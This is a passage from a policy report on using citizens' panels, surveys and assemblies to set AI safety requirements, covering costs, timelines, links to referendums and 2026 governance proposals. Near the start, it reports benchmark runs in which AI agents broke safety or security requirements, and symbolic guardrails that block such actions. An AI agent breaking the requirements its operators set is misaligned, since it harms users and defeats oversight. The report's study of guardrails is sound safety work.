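### The case for vague requirements

Many people would object to this much precision. Laws require "reasonable care" because no legislature can list every careless act, and judges apply the phrase to situations nobody foresaw. Language models can now apply broad instructions in a similar way. If a developer tells a model to ask before any high-stakes action, the model will often recognise one that is on no list, such as sending an angry resignation letter.

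Precise rules can also fail in ways that vague ones don't. Hong and colleagues discuss an airline's rule that its agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Software can enforce a stricter version that blocks compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation", so a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get nothing.

The objection holds for a large share of requirements. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for three agents. One books travel and handles other customer requests, one assists drivers, and one manages medical records. Language models had written the requirements for the medical agent. Simple software or other symbolic guardrails could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74 per cent). For the rest, such as keeping a neutral tone or not making things up, a language model's judgement is the best available check.

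It is much weaker for actions that nobody can undo. On the customer-service benchmark, replacing the language model GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 reduced the share of runs that broke a safety or security requirement from 52 to 20 per cent. Newer models may do better, but a developer can't promise that a model's judgement will never fail. The symbolic guardrails eliminated a large class of violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn from a blocked action what went wrong and try something safer.

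When a judge interprets "reasonable care", the parties can read the reasons and appeal, but a user may never learn that a model has classified an action as not high-stakes. Vague wording also lets the developer settle the public's disagreements about which actions are high-stakes without anyone else noticing.

A developer could use both kinds of requirement for the same agent. Ordinary software would require approval for every action on a fixed list, such as payments above £100 and permanent deletions. For everything else, the agent would follow the public's original sentence and ask for approval whenever an action might be high-stakes. If the agent misjudged one of these actions, the developer could show the case to a panel and ask whether that kind of action belongs on the list.

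## What do panels and mass processes cost in money and time?

National panels in Europe have cost from about half a million pounds to six million euros. Their published totals are hard to compare because they cover different things.

| Panel | Total | Members | Cost per member | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French climate convention, 2019–21 | €5.97m | 150 | €39,800 | Members' pay, facilitation, hosting and temporary staff, but apparently not the normal salaries of about 50 permanent staff who helped |
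| Irish assembly on gender equality, 2019–22 | €1.50m | 99 | €15,200 | Services and staff pay |
| Irish assembly on biodiversity, 2022–23 | €0.95m | 99 | €9,600 | Services and part of the staff pay |
| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 | £0.52m | 108 | £4,800 | Money received from Parliament and two foundations, which may differ from what the organisers spent |

The French total comes from the government's reply to a written question by the member of parliament Sitzenstuhl, in *Coût de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*. Ireland's prime minister gave the Irish totals, recorded in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate* (2025). The British figure comes from Climate Assembly UK's *Budget*.

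Local panels are cheaper, but their budgets can also understate the full cost. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* (2025) reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, budgeted $150,000 for its assembly, but private money, help from non-profits and volunteered staff time brought the real value close to half a million dollars. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* gives costs ranging from €23,000 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France.

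### Cost per person and cost per hour

The French climate convention cost four times as much per member as the Irish biodiversity assembly, but its members also worked for longer. They met for seven sessions, the last of which took three days, according to CESE's *Revoir la dernière session de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020). If every session was that long and each day had six working hours, each member worked 126 hours, at a cost of €316 an hour. *Reflections from the field* reports that the Irish members met for one day and five weekends, which is about 66 hours at six hours a day, at a cost of €146 an hour. On these assumptions, the French convention cost about twice as much per hour.

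Changing the unit matters even more when comparing panels with online methods. Involve, a British charity that runs panels, estimates in *How much does a citizens’ jury cost?* that a jury of 12 to 30 people costs £60,000 to £200,000 and lasts two to seven days. Its *How much does a citizens’ assembly cost?* gives £150,000 to £750,000 for an assembly of 50 to 250 people. Prices for online deliberative polls are harder to find. The Civic Tech Field Guide (2024), a directory of participation tools, lists the price of Stanford's platform as "Not public".

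The first three rows of the table below are based on six-hour days and on pairing the ends of Involve's ranges, which Involve does not do. The budgets in the last three rows are invented.

| Method | People and time | Total | Per participant | Per participant-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short jury | 12 people, 2 days | £60,000 | £5,000 | £417 |
| Long jury | 30 people, 7 days | £200,000 | £6,667 | £159 |
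| Assembly | 50 people, 4 days | £150,000 | £3,000 | £125 |
| Online deliberative poll | 500 people, 12 hours | £300,000 | £600 | £50 |
| Representative survey | 1,000 people, 15 minutes | £20,000 | £20 | £80 |
| Open consultation | 20,000 people, 3 minutes | £150,000 | £7.50 | £150 |

The open consultation costs the least per participant but more per hour than the assembly. The short jury costs less per member than the long one but more than twice as much per hour, because preparing two days of meetings requires much of the same work as preparing seven.

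How the consultation's cost compares with the assembly's depends on turnout. If 200,000 people answered and the budget stayed the same, each hour of participation would cost £15. A consultation that takes each person three minutes costs more per hour than this assembly if it spends over £6.25 per participant. Neither unit measures whether the result is useful. Cost per recommendation would be an even worse measure, because a panel could halve it by splitting each recommendation in two.

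Organisers of an online deliberative poll also have to pay to survey people who never deliberate. For Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, YouGov surveyed 16,344 people to get 1,545 participants. If each interview cost £5, recruitment would come to £53 per participant, and the control group's second survey would add to that. But software can replace the moderators. In groups of 13, as in Dallas, 1,545 people would need about 119 human moderators, which is why *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* tests an automated moderator as a cheaper way to include more people.

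### Where a panel's money goes

The French government's reply breaks down the climate convention's costs. The items add up to €5.87 million, about €107,000 less than the stated total.

| Item | Cost | Share of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | €2,091,582 | 36% |
| Logistics, such as cleaning, set-up and insurance | €852,702 | 15% |
| Short contracts and staff allowances | €837,815 | 14% |
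| Members' travel, meals and accommodation | €814,288 | 14% |
| Communication | €499,672 | 9% |
| Payments to members | €489,220 | 8% |
| Selection by lottery | €282,423 | 5% |

Experts have no separate budget line. In Ireland they cost little, since speakers received only travel expenses. According to the Oireachtas (2022), the gender equality assembly's expert advisory group shared honoraria of €34,000, about 2 per cent of the total cost. An AI panel might have to pay more if it wanted engineers who did not work for the developer.

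Staff accounted for just over half of the gender equality assembly's cost, but their time is easy to overlook. The Scottish government cannot give a comparable figure for its two national assemblies because nobody recorded the hours of the existing civil servants who helped (*Citizens’ Assembly of Scotland costs and Ministerial Papers*). In *La participation citoyenne au Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE)*, an audit for the French Senate, Bilhac (2023) found that for as long as the convention on the end of life lasted, it occupied two-thirds of the staff of the advisory chamber that runs France's conventions.

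Meeting online saves money on venues. Ireland's 2016–18 assembly spent €544,000 on conference rooms, catering and accommodation. The gender equality assembly, which moved online during the pandemic, spent €87,000, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Procurement and Costs*. But its staff cost about €107,000 more than the earlier assembly's, so the total fell by only about a quarter. Scotland's first assembly cost £0.938 million against a budget of £1.37 million. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* attributes the underspend mainly to holding four meetings in person instead of six.

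Bilhac recommends holding some sessions online, holding fewer sessions overall and using more facilitators from the chamber's own staff. At the end-of-life convention, five of the chamber's employees joined a team of 27 facilitators, which saved €0.3 million. But the cost of hosting members rose by €0.68 million, partly because the chamber could not negotiate prices for travel and hotels.

### What an open process leaves off the bill

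An open website costs little to set up, because software such as Polis is free to license and participants don't need hotel rooms. Most of the expense comes later, and the organisers' existing staff may do the work without anyone recording their hours. The figures here are illustrative.

- **Moderation and analysis.** Reading 10,000 comments at two minutes each takes 333 hours, or about nine weeks for one full-time employee. Language models can do a first sort, but people still have to check it, because a model can miss points that a human reader would notice, as happened in OpenAI's Model Spec exercise.
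- **Identity checks.** At £1 per person, checking a million participants would cost more than Scotland's entire first assembly. Skipping the checks is risky, because at five cents per automated survey response, a thousand fakes cost about $50.
- **Publicity.** Organisers who rely on free publicity will mostly reach people who already follow the subject. Reaching others takes advertising or staff who visit community groups.
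- **Participants' time.** At £12 an hour, three minutes of unpaid work from each of a million people would be worth £600,000.

Panels also rely on cheap labour, but their members' contribution is easier to see because many organisers pay for it.

### What members give up

The 2025 French convention on how children's days and weeks are organised took 21 days from each of its 133 members (Charbonnier, 2025, *Les temps de l'enfant*). Even four days can be hard to fit in. Involve's *Innovation in Democracy Programme Evaluation*, which covers three English local assemblies held in 2019, quotes a member with a full-time job and parents to look after who was "absolutely exhausted" by the end of the month.

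Countries compensate members differently. Members of the French climate convention received €86.04 a day, the rate for criminal juries, plus €10.03 for each hour of lost work. That is about €156 for a seven-hour working day, so anyone earning more than €22 an hour lost money by attending on a workday. Scotland gave members of its climate assembly £200 per weekend. Irish assemblies only paid expenses and contributed to childcare costs until the chair of the 2016–18 assembly recommended some recognition for members. Members of the next assembly each received a €500 voucher.

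Low pay probably keeps some people away, but there is little evidence on how many. The English evaluation found that members appreciated being paid, though payment may not have been every member's reason for taking part. However, the evaluators interviewed people who had accepted, so they would have missed anyone who could not afford to take part. DemocracyNext considers the main motivation to be a public institution's promise to take the recommendations into account. Chwalisz also links such a commitment to higher response rates and fewer dropouts. A developer that wants shift workers on its panel therefore has reason to offer both payment and this commitment.

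Better pay is affordable. Doubling members' pay would have added about 8 per cent to the cost of the French climate convention. Practical help can matter as much as cash. Boulder, Colorado, pays panel members $1,000 each and provides childcare, translation and transport. The organisers of one English assembly hired a mobility van so that a member who had barely left home for six months could join a walking tour.

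### How many months a panel takes

DemocracyNext advises allowing at least two months to secure a commitment and design the panel, and says the lottery can take another two. The meetings then take 6.6 weeks on average, according to Chwalisz's figures for the OECD. In total, about five and a half months pass before the report is finished. National panels take longer. The French climate convention met over nine months and the Irish biodiversity assembly over eight. The Irish government did not respond until 2024, about a year or more after the assembly's last meeting.

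Trying to save time can make the result less precise. The organisers of the English assemblies started work with the three councils in spring 2019 and held the meetings between September and December. All three councils later wished they had had longer to prepare. Members had 24 hours together over four days, some experts were cut off after five minutes, and tables could sometimes ask each expert only one question. One council said it might have added a third weekend with a bigger budget. In Test Valley, members ran out of time to refine their proposals, and many of the final statements were so similar that the vote confused people. Every proposal won support from at least half the members, so the results would give an engineer little help in deciding which to put first.

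AI can change a lot in that time. Two studies from 2026 described earlier used Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, so a panel that learned about Opus 5 might report after Opus 5.5 had come out. ARIA's programme had a similar problem when it changed direction only eight months after its public input teams were due to start.

Mass methods are much faster. Anthropic's interviews with Claude users took only a week, though designing them and analysing the answers took additional time.

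### Which requirements go out of date

Some requirements still apply when a new model is released. For example, "The agent may make at most one unapproved payment per million" limits a harm, and it means the same thing whichever model runs the agent. The value behind it, that people should control their own money, should last even longer.

Rules based on what AI systems can currently do go out of date quickly. In 2019, British jurors chose accuracy over explanations for diagnosing strokes. If someone builds an equally accurate system that also explains its diagnoses, the trade-off they voted on will no longer exist. A fixed list of payments and deletions that need approval will also go out of date, because it won't cover new actions that agents learn to perform next year.

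Kyi and colleagues think it is unreasonable to redesign consent to data use for every new application. They would rather focus on the principles behind consent, while people stay free to revise or withdraw it. For safety requirements, principles last longest but are the hardest to check. Limits on harm are the best compromise because they can be exact without mentioning how the system works.

When a panel does need a rule about a capability, the rule can include the condition that justified it. For example: "Robots must keep to walking pace on ice until tests show that they can stop within half a metre at higher speeds." Engineers can work out from this when to reopen the question, which they couldn't do from a speed limit alone.

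### Keeping the answers current

A developer could keep a standing panel, recall former members when something changes, or survey the public continuously.

A standing panel can start work without months of preparation. DemocracyNext argues that permanent arrangements also make each assembly cheaper to organise. The saving would have to come mostly from staff, design and facilitation, because the lottery was only 5 per cent of the French costs. The main drawback is that long-serving members learn the developer's way of thinking and become less like the public, so some should be replaced regularly, which means training newcomers.

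Recalling former members is cheaper when questions come up only occasionally. *Written evidence submitted by Dr Alan Renwick, Constitution Unit, University College London* proposed reconvening Climate Assembly UK in September 2021. At the Irish biodiversity assembly's average of about €875 per member per day, two days with 99 people would cost roughly €173,000, and probably less because the members have already been selected and know the basics. But some members will have moved away or lost interest. Those who return may have forgotten the arguments, and their opinions may have drifted back, as participants' opinions did after America in One Room. A recall therefore needs time for members to review what they learned, and works best for a narrow question, such as whether a new kind of action belongs on the approval list.

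A continuous survey puts the same questions to a fresh random sample every month or quarter. It's the cheapest way to detect a change in opinion, but it can reliably detect only fairly large changes. With 1,000 people in each round and opinion evenly divided, a change of less than about 4.4 percentage points between two rounds could easily be chance. The respondents also haven't studied the question, so a shift may be a reaction to a frightening headline. A developer should not rewrite a specification because of such a shift, but it would be a good reason to recall the panel.

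For a product that changes every few months, recalling the same panel looks like the best default, with a survey to pick up changes in public opinion and engineers to report changes in the system. A standing panel becomes worth its cost when recalls are almost continuous. If the developer makes a new kind of product, such as a robot that enters people's houses instead of staying on the pavement, it should draw a new panel, because the old members never considered who the new product would put at risk.

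## How can panels be joined to mass votes and permanent institutions?

Voters in a mass vote have little reason to study the question, and a panel that can study it closely leaves out nearly everybody, so governments have tried using both on the same decision. A panel can write a proposal for the public to vote on, brief voters on somebody else's proposal, or work through concerns that thousands of people have sent in. A few governments have also made panels permanent and linked them to an elected council or parliament.

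All these arrangements add a step in which one group hands its work to another. Officials usually manage that step, and they can drop details or keep only the proposals they like.

### A panel proposes and the public votes

Ireland's best-known panel met from 2016 to 2018. Its members recommended replacing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, the government drafted an amendment, and voters approved it in May 2018.

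In British Columbia, Canada, 160 people spent most of 2004 studying how the province elects its parliament. They recommended the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and each district elects several members. In a 2005 referendum, a majority of voters supported the change, as did majorities in 77 of the 79 districts, but it fell short of the 60 per cent threshold the government had set.

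| Referendum | What the panel had recommended | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2018 | Replace the ban on abortion | 66.4% | Passed |
| British Columbia, 2005 | Adopt the single transferable vote | 57.7% | Failed (60% needed) |
| British Columbia, 2009 | The same | 39.1% | Failed (60% needed) |
| Ireland, 2024 (family) | Protect families not based on marriage | 32.3% | Failed |
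| Ireland, 2024 (care) | Oblige the state to support care | 26.1% | Failed |

The public makes the final decision in this arrangement, so nobody has to defer to a panel they had no part in, which answers much of Lafont's objection. But a ballot can include very little of what a panel writes. The Irish panel voted on which reasons should allow a woman to have an abortion, and up to which week of pregnancy. The ballot asked only whether to remove the ban and let parliament make the law. The government published an outline of that law before the vote, so people could at least see what would probably follow.

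In Ireland's two 2024 referendums, the wording put to voters differed from what the panel had recommended. The citizens' assembly on gender equality wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care at home and in the wider community. The government's amendment said that the state would "strive" to support care within families. A separate amendment extended the protection of the family to "durable relationships" without defining them. Someone who fully agreed with the panel's report could therefore have had good reasons to vote no, so the two defeats do not show that the public rejected the panel's recommendations.

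The same could easily happen to a safety requirement, because its meaning depends on exact terms and numbers. The simplest protection is to let the panel approve the final wording of the question. If officials want to change it, they should have to go back to the members first.

Another problem is that a single question covering several rules can fail even when most voters support each rule. Suppose a panel recommends five rules for AI agents and 80 per cent of voters support each one. If people vote no whenever they dislike any of the five, and their opinions on the rules are unrelated, only 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, will vote yes. Separate questions avoid this, but most voters will not study five questions about AI agents.

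Voters also have to know that the panel exists. The political scientist Fred Cutler and colleagues found that many British Columbians knew little about their province's panel in 2005, and that those who knew about it were more likely to support its proposal. People who follow politics may differ from other voters in other ways, so this doesn't prove that publicity would have won the vote. Still, support for the same voting system was almost 19 points lower four years later, long after the panel had disbanded. A panel's recommendation evidently soon loses influence unless somebody keeps explaining it.

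Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies, but the experiment failed because of low turnout (Frazier, 2026, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*). A company that wants a binding vote on safety rules would also have to include people who don't use its products, and it has no electoral roll for them.

### A panel informs the voters

Oregon gives panels a more modest job. Any group that collects enough signatures can put a proposed law to a statewide vote, so voters may face several complicated measures at once. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, which started in 2010, about two dozen randomly selected voters spend several days studying one measure and questioning both campaigns and independent experts. They then write a one-page statement of the most important facts and the best arguments on each side. The state prints this statement in the official pamphlet it sends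 to voters.

The communication scholar John Gastil and colleagues tested these statements in survey experiments. They randomly chose which voters would read a statement, then asked everyone whether certain factual claims about the measure were true. Those who read the statement answered more accurately than the others, even when the correct answer was awkward for their own political side. Because the readers were chosen at random, the difference cannot be due to better-informed people choosing to read the statement.

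The effect on elections is smaller, because many voters never read the statement. In 2010 a panel voted 21 to 3 against a measure to lengthen prison sentences for some repeat offenders. In an experiment, people who read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the measure, but about 57 per cent of voters approved it in the election. Later surveys suggested that only about half of Oregon's voters knew the review existed. If a statement lowers support by 20 points among its readers, and a quarter of voters read it, overall support falls by five points.

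This method loses less detail than a referendum on the panel's own proposal, since the panel does not have to reduce its conclusions to a yes or no. But the panel can only warn voters about flaws in a measure, such as an undefined term, and cannot rewrite it.

AI developers could copy Oregon's approach at little cost. When a company surveys thousands of people about a safety rule, it could show a randomly chosen half of them a page written by a panel. A 500-word page would add about two minutes to the survey. The difference between the two halves' answers would show how far the panel's reasons persuade people who were not there, which is what Fishkin and Lafont disagree about.

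### The crowd sets the agenda and a panel works on it

Open calls are good at finding problems but bad at measuring opinion, so it makes sense to collect concerns from a crowd and let a panel work out what to do about them. How well this works depends on whether the panel uses the crowd's concerns.

In response to the "yellow vest" protests of 2018–19, the French government invited everyone to take part in a Great National Debate. People made about 1.9 million contributions online and attended some 10,000 local meetings between January and March 2019. The randomly selected regional panels met in March, but analysts didn't publish their summary of the contributions until April, so the panels could not work systematically from what the public had said. The government also chose both the four themes and what to do with the results. President Macron cut income tax but refused to bring back the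 wealth tax, whose return many protesters had demanded.

Germany linked the two groups more closely in a 2024 forum on disinformation, run by the Bertelsmann Foundation with support from the interior ministry. More than 400,000 people took part online, where they could propose measures and rate other people's. A panel of about 120 randomly selected people used this material to write recommendations and handed them to the interior minister that September. The governing coalition collapsed less than two months later. A combined process takes many months, so the officials who promised to listen may have left office by the time it ends.

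The British think tank Demos is testing a process that goes back and forth. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial in the London borough of Camden with four phases:

1. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care.
2. Organisers randomly selected 41 of them, to reflect Camden's population, for three online sessions.
3. All residents could comment on the ideas that the 41 had produced.
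4. The 41 met again to consider the comments and reach their conclusions.

The third phase is the most useful addition because it can reveal something the small group has missed in time to change the result. In the French debate, by contrast, the public spoke only at the start.

Demos also tried to make the second phase cheaper to expand. Some small-group discussions had a trained facilitator, while in others the participants managed themselves and the software prompted anyone who had not spoken. Between 83 and 93 per cent of participants felt that they had opportunities to share their ideas in the self-managed discussions. But some groups sat in silence at first, and one participant reported that two others "hardly said a word". This is consistent with the high percentages, because two people in a group of 41 are only 5 per cent. Demos concludes that whether discussions can do without facilitators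 is still an open question. The organisers had also made part of the discussion audio-only to encourage shy members, but Demos found that people wanted to see one another.

Engaged California, a state programme that began in February 2025, used a similar sequence for AI and jobs in 2026. *California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026) explains that any resident could describe how AI was affecting their work and what the government should do about it. The state then planned to choose participants for small online discussion groups by lottery from those who had volunteered, base the topics on the first round's answers, and send a report to policymakers in the autumn.

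Both Camden and California draw the small group from people who have already answered the open call, which makes self-selection worse. Suppose half the population is worried about AI, and worried people are twice as likely as others to fill in the questionnaire. If those who fill it in are also twice as likely to volunteer for a discussion when they are worried, worried people are four times as likely as others to be in the pool of volunteers, and make up 80 per cent of it. As with interest in politics, quotas on age or income may not correct this. A better design would draw the panel from fresh random invitations and give it the crowd's answers as evidence.

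The amount of material is another difficulty. In an earlier round, more than 1,450 Californian state employees sent in over 2,500 ideas for making government more efficient. The organisers sorted them into 10 themes and 65 subthemes, an average of about 38 ideas per subtheme. A panel could read that list of subthemes, but a rare and serious hazard could be overlooked in a subtheme with 37 ordinary complaints, so organisers should mark any report of severe harm separately.

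An order that California's governor issued in May 2026 requires departments to use the findings on AI "to the extent practicable". This is more than a promise to listen, but it lets each department decide what is practicable. A stronger order would make departments publish a reason for every finding they set aside. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can attract participants without giving them real influence. Adding a panel after the online phase doesn't remove that danger, because officials can ignore the panel too.

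### A permanent panel beside an elected body

A temporary panel depends on someone in power wanting it. East Belgium, a German-speaking region of fewer than 80,000 people, has had a permanent system since 2019. A Citizens' Council of 24 people, who serve for 18 months, decides which topics need a panel. For each topic, it convenes a separate panel of 25 to 50 people, chosen by lot, to write recommendations. Members of the regional parliament have to discuss these with the panel and give reasons if they reject any. The Council then tracks what happens to the recommendations parliament accepted.

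Paris created a permanent Citizens' Assembly in 2021, with 100 residents chosen by lot who serve for a year. Besides advising the elected city council, they can draft a bill for it. The council adopted one on homelessness in July 2024. Drafting the text themselves protects members against the kind of rewriting that happened in Ireland, although the council can still amend or reject the bill.

Unlike the other combinations, a permanent body prevents the sponsor from avoiding an uncomfortable subject by never asking about it, and can still follow up on the recommendations a year later. An AI company's forums do neither, because the company picks the subject and the participants go home afterwards.

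However, these bodies have little power of their own. East Belgium's parliament can reject every recommendation as long as it explains why. The Council that sets the agenda has only 24 members, so it can easily have no one who knows about a particular danger. Outsiders can submit topics, but this helps only if they know the Council exists. Meeting regularly should make a panel better known over time, but a permanent body may be no more visible than a temporary one if its recommendations never make the news.

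*AI and democratic publics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that research on AI and democracy should focus on enduring publics, and how AI may change them, instead of on sortition and deliberation. Enduring publics are the large groups whose shared opinions shape collective behaviour. The argument is a fair warning against treating a panel as a substitute for public opinion. But a regulator who has to set a limit on risk this year cannot wait for that research, and a panel can at least consider the limit.

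Landemore would go much further than East Belgium or Paris. In her latest book, she calls electoral democracy beyond repair and wants citizens to rule without elected politicians. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of the book, argues that her system would make politics less democratic. This criticism applies less to a panel that works beside an elected body, since voters can still remove the politicians who accept or ignore its advice. It matters more for AI because some of the newest proposals are for global panels, which would have no elected body to work beside.

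### The AI proposals of 2026

The public has an opinion about the speed of AI development but few ways to act on it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55 to 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These figures don't show how much slower people want development to be, or what they would give up for it. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, Frazier (2026) notes that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge a particular policy.

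Several writers have suggested panels to fill this gap. The table compares their proposals, none of which has any authority over AI companies yet.

| Proposal | Mandate | Membership | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore and Tang's global assembly | The pace of frontier AI | People who reflect humanity's diversity, independent of AI companies and governments | Reassures rivals, without coercion |
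| Landemore's three-stage process | A global constitution for AI | Chatbot users first, then online groups and citizens' assemblies | Moral and diplomatic pressure |
| Frazier's council | Choose three constitutions for AI models | 100 randomly selected Americans, for two years | Companies must adopt one to win certain federal contracts |
| Citizens' Track | Bring public deliberation into international meetings | Many local and international assemblies | Officials hear and consider the results |
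| Xiyue's division of tasks | Set values beforehand and review conduct afterwards | Citizens' assemblies in general | Sets limits for officials, who handle emergencies |

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower development of the most powerful AI models, and the heads of rival companies agreed. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that agreement is not enough, because each company and each government fears that the others will race ahead. They compare the situation to Rousseau's "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each can catch a hare alone. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter chases it only if he stops trusting the others to stay.

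Some invented payoffs make the logic clearer. The table shows what one company gets, depending on what its only rival does.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 3 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3, so it should slow down if q is above 3/4. That level of trust is harder to reach with more rivals. If four rivals each independently have a 90 per cent chance of keeping to the deal, the chance that all four do is only 66 per cent.

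Landemore and Tang therefore think the players need assurance rather than coercion. Assurance requires a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness they all trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access to their systems, but Landemore and Tang doubt that this would reassure a rival, since the companies would hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves. A global assembly that belongs to no company or government could be a more credible witness.

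The argument depends on whether racing alone is worth less than slowing down together. Suppose a company that races while its rival slows down gets 5 instead of 3. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so no amount of trust would change the decision. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which only a penalty or a reward could solve. Landemore and Tang deny that AI is a prisoner's dilemma, because a lead that ends in disaster ruins the leader too. The American president, Donald Trump, seems to disagree, as Hendrix quotes his view that "whoever wins AI, wins".

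An assembly could help if governments see their situation as a stag hunt but do not trust each other. It could do little if they believe that the winner takes everything. It might change some people's estimate of the payoffs by publicising the dangers, though that would work more slowly than witnessing an agreement.

A company that followed the assembly's advice might also face trouble from its own government. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. But according to *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (Eunews, 2026), a White House adviser told them they were free to slow down on their own. Given these mixed signals, a global assembly's approval would give a company little protection.

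### A faster route through chatbots

Landemore had made a broader proposal a month earlier. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, the AI revolution, had already put the case for citizens' assemblies on AI. By August 2026 she thought there might not be time to start with them. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she suggests three stages:

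1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do. Within months, AI models turn the answers into a draft constitution, with regional differences kept visible.
2. People discuss the draft with each other online, in groups with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies consider the main issues, ideally with referendums. A global assembly then approves, amends or replaces the earlier drafts.

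If time runs out, the world at least has the first draft. Landemore admits that the people who answer may not be representative. This is a bigger problem than the scale suggests. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, about 11 per cent of the world's population. If all of them answered a yes-or-no question on which the world was evenly divided, and the correlation between using ChatGPT and opinion was 0.05, Meng's formula would give an error of about 7 percentage points. A random sample of about 50 people would be equally accurate.

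Landemore also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 AI models with people in 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average person, so they might distort the answers while summarising them. She suggests using several models so that their disagreements would be on record, though a few companies would still control them all.

The later stages are supposed to correct such mistakes. But people who receive a finished draft often change details rather than start again, so the first stage could have more influence than its quality deserves. A global assembly could reduce this risk by listing its own priorities before it reads the draft.

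Landemore doesn't expect courts to enforce the constitution. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. States that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips. That might persuade a small country that needs chips, but probably not the countries that control them. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes a Global AI Assembly as part of a plan with much stronger powers, including public ownership stakes in AI companies. That plan would meet even more resistance from the governments and companies that would have to give up power.

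### A council that chooses constitutions

Frazier's proposal has a clearer source of power, the US government's purchasing budget. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would spend three months learning about AI, then choose three constitutions like the one Anthropic uses to train Claude. To sell a model under federal contracts with this requirement, companies would have to train it on one of the three. They could give up those contracts, or sell differently trained models to everyone else. Frazier expects private customers to start asking for the approved models too.

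Council members would choose from submitted constitutions rather than write their own. AI companies, universities, non-profits and anyone who collected 100,000 signatures online could submit one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would check the submissions and test how models trained on them behave. The chosen constitutions would last two years, but the Center could recall the council earlier if AI capabilities changed.

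Selecting is quicker than drafting and avoids the vague compromises that groups often write, but it gives much of the power to whoever supplies the options. If all three winning constitutions came from AI companies, those companies could carry on as before with public approval. The signature route is a partial safeguard, although it favours organised groups and needs strong identity checks. Frazier would also have experts from government and industry compile the training materials, so the companies could influence both the options and the briefing. Critics of the industry should have an equal part in writing those materials.

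A constitution of broad principles would also be hard for procurement officers to enforce. The council could help by adding a few measurable limits, such as a maximum rate of unapproved payments in a standard test.

Finally, the scheme depends on the government's support. An administration that favours faster development could drop the condition from its contracts or appoint people who share its views to the Center. A law would be harder to reverse, but Congress would have to pass it.

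### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. A group of researchers and campaigners launched the Citizens' Track alongside the Dialogue to give ordinary people a place in such meetings. They took the idea from the COP30 climate summit, where organisers had launched a citizens' track.

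In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies describes a system in which communities around the world would hold their own assemblies on AI, and international meetings would create "docking points", set times for officials to hear and consider the results. Funders would pay for the local assemblies and for deliberation between countries. By September 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

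This is the easiest of the proposals to start, because it needs no new treaty or law and local groups can begin on their own. It also reaches people whom a survey of chatbot users would miss. Its weakness is that the UN Dialogue cannot order a company to do anything, so even a perfect docking point would connect the public only to a discussion. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* gives the Dialogue's purpose as discussing cooperation and sharing good practice.

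The local results may also be hard to combine. If 200 communities each choose their own question and recruit in their own way, officials can quote whichever result suits them. The organisers could limit this by asking every assembly to answer two or three shared questions and publish how it chose its members. Each assembly could spend the rest of its time on local concerns.

### Incidents, secrecy and speed

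*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) divides AI governance into four tasks. It argues that assemblies are well suited to setting values and acceptable levels of risk, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They should not diagnose technical incidents, because that work requires specialists, speed and sometimes dangerous information. In an emergency, officials should choose the response, but within limits that an assembly has set in advance.

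An assembly on delivery robots might decide that after any serious injury, the operator must stop all robots of that type within an hour and may restart them only when an independent engineer has found the cause. The operator would follow this rule without anyone needing to convene the assembly on the day of an accident. A later assembly could examine whether an hour was too long.

This is a good answer to the objection that assemblies are too slow, at least for foreseeable emergencies. Unforeseen ones need a default rule, such as allowing officials to stop a system for two weeks but requiring wider approval to keep it off for longer. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* gives another reply, that slowing decisions down a little may be useful when legitimacy and safety matter. That applies to releasing a new model, which a company can postpone, but not to stopping a system that is already causing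 harm.

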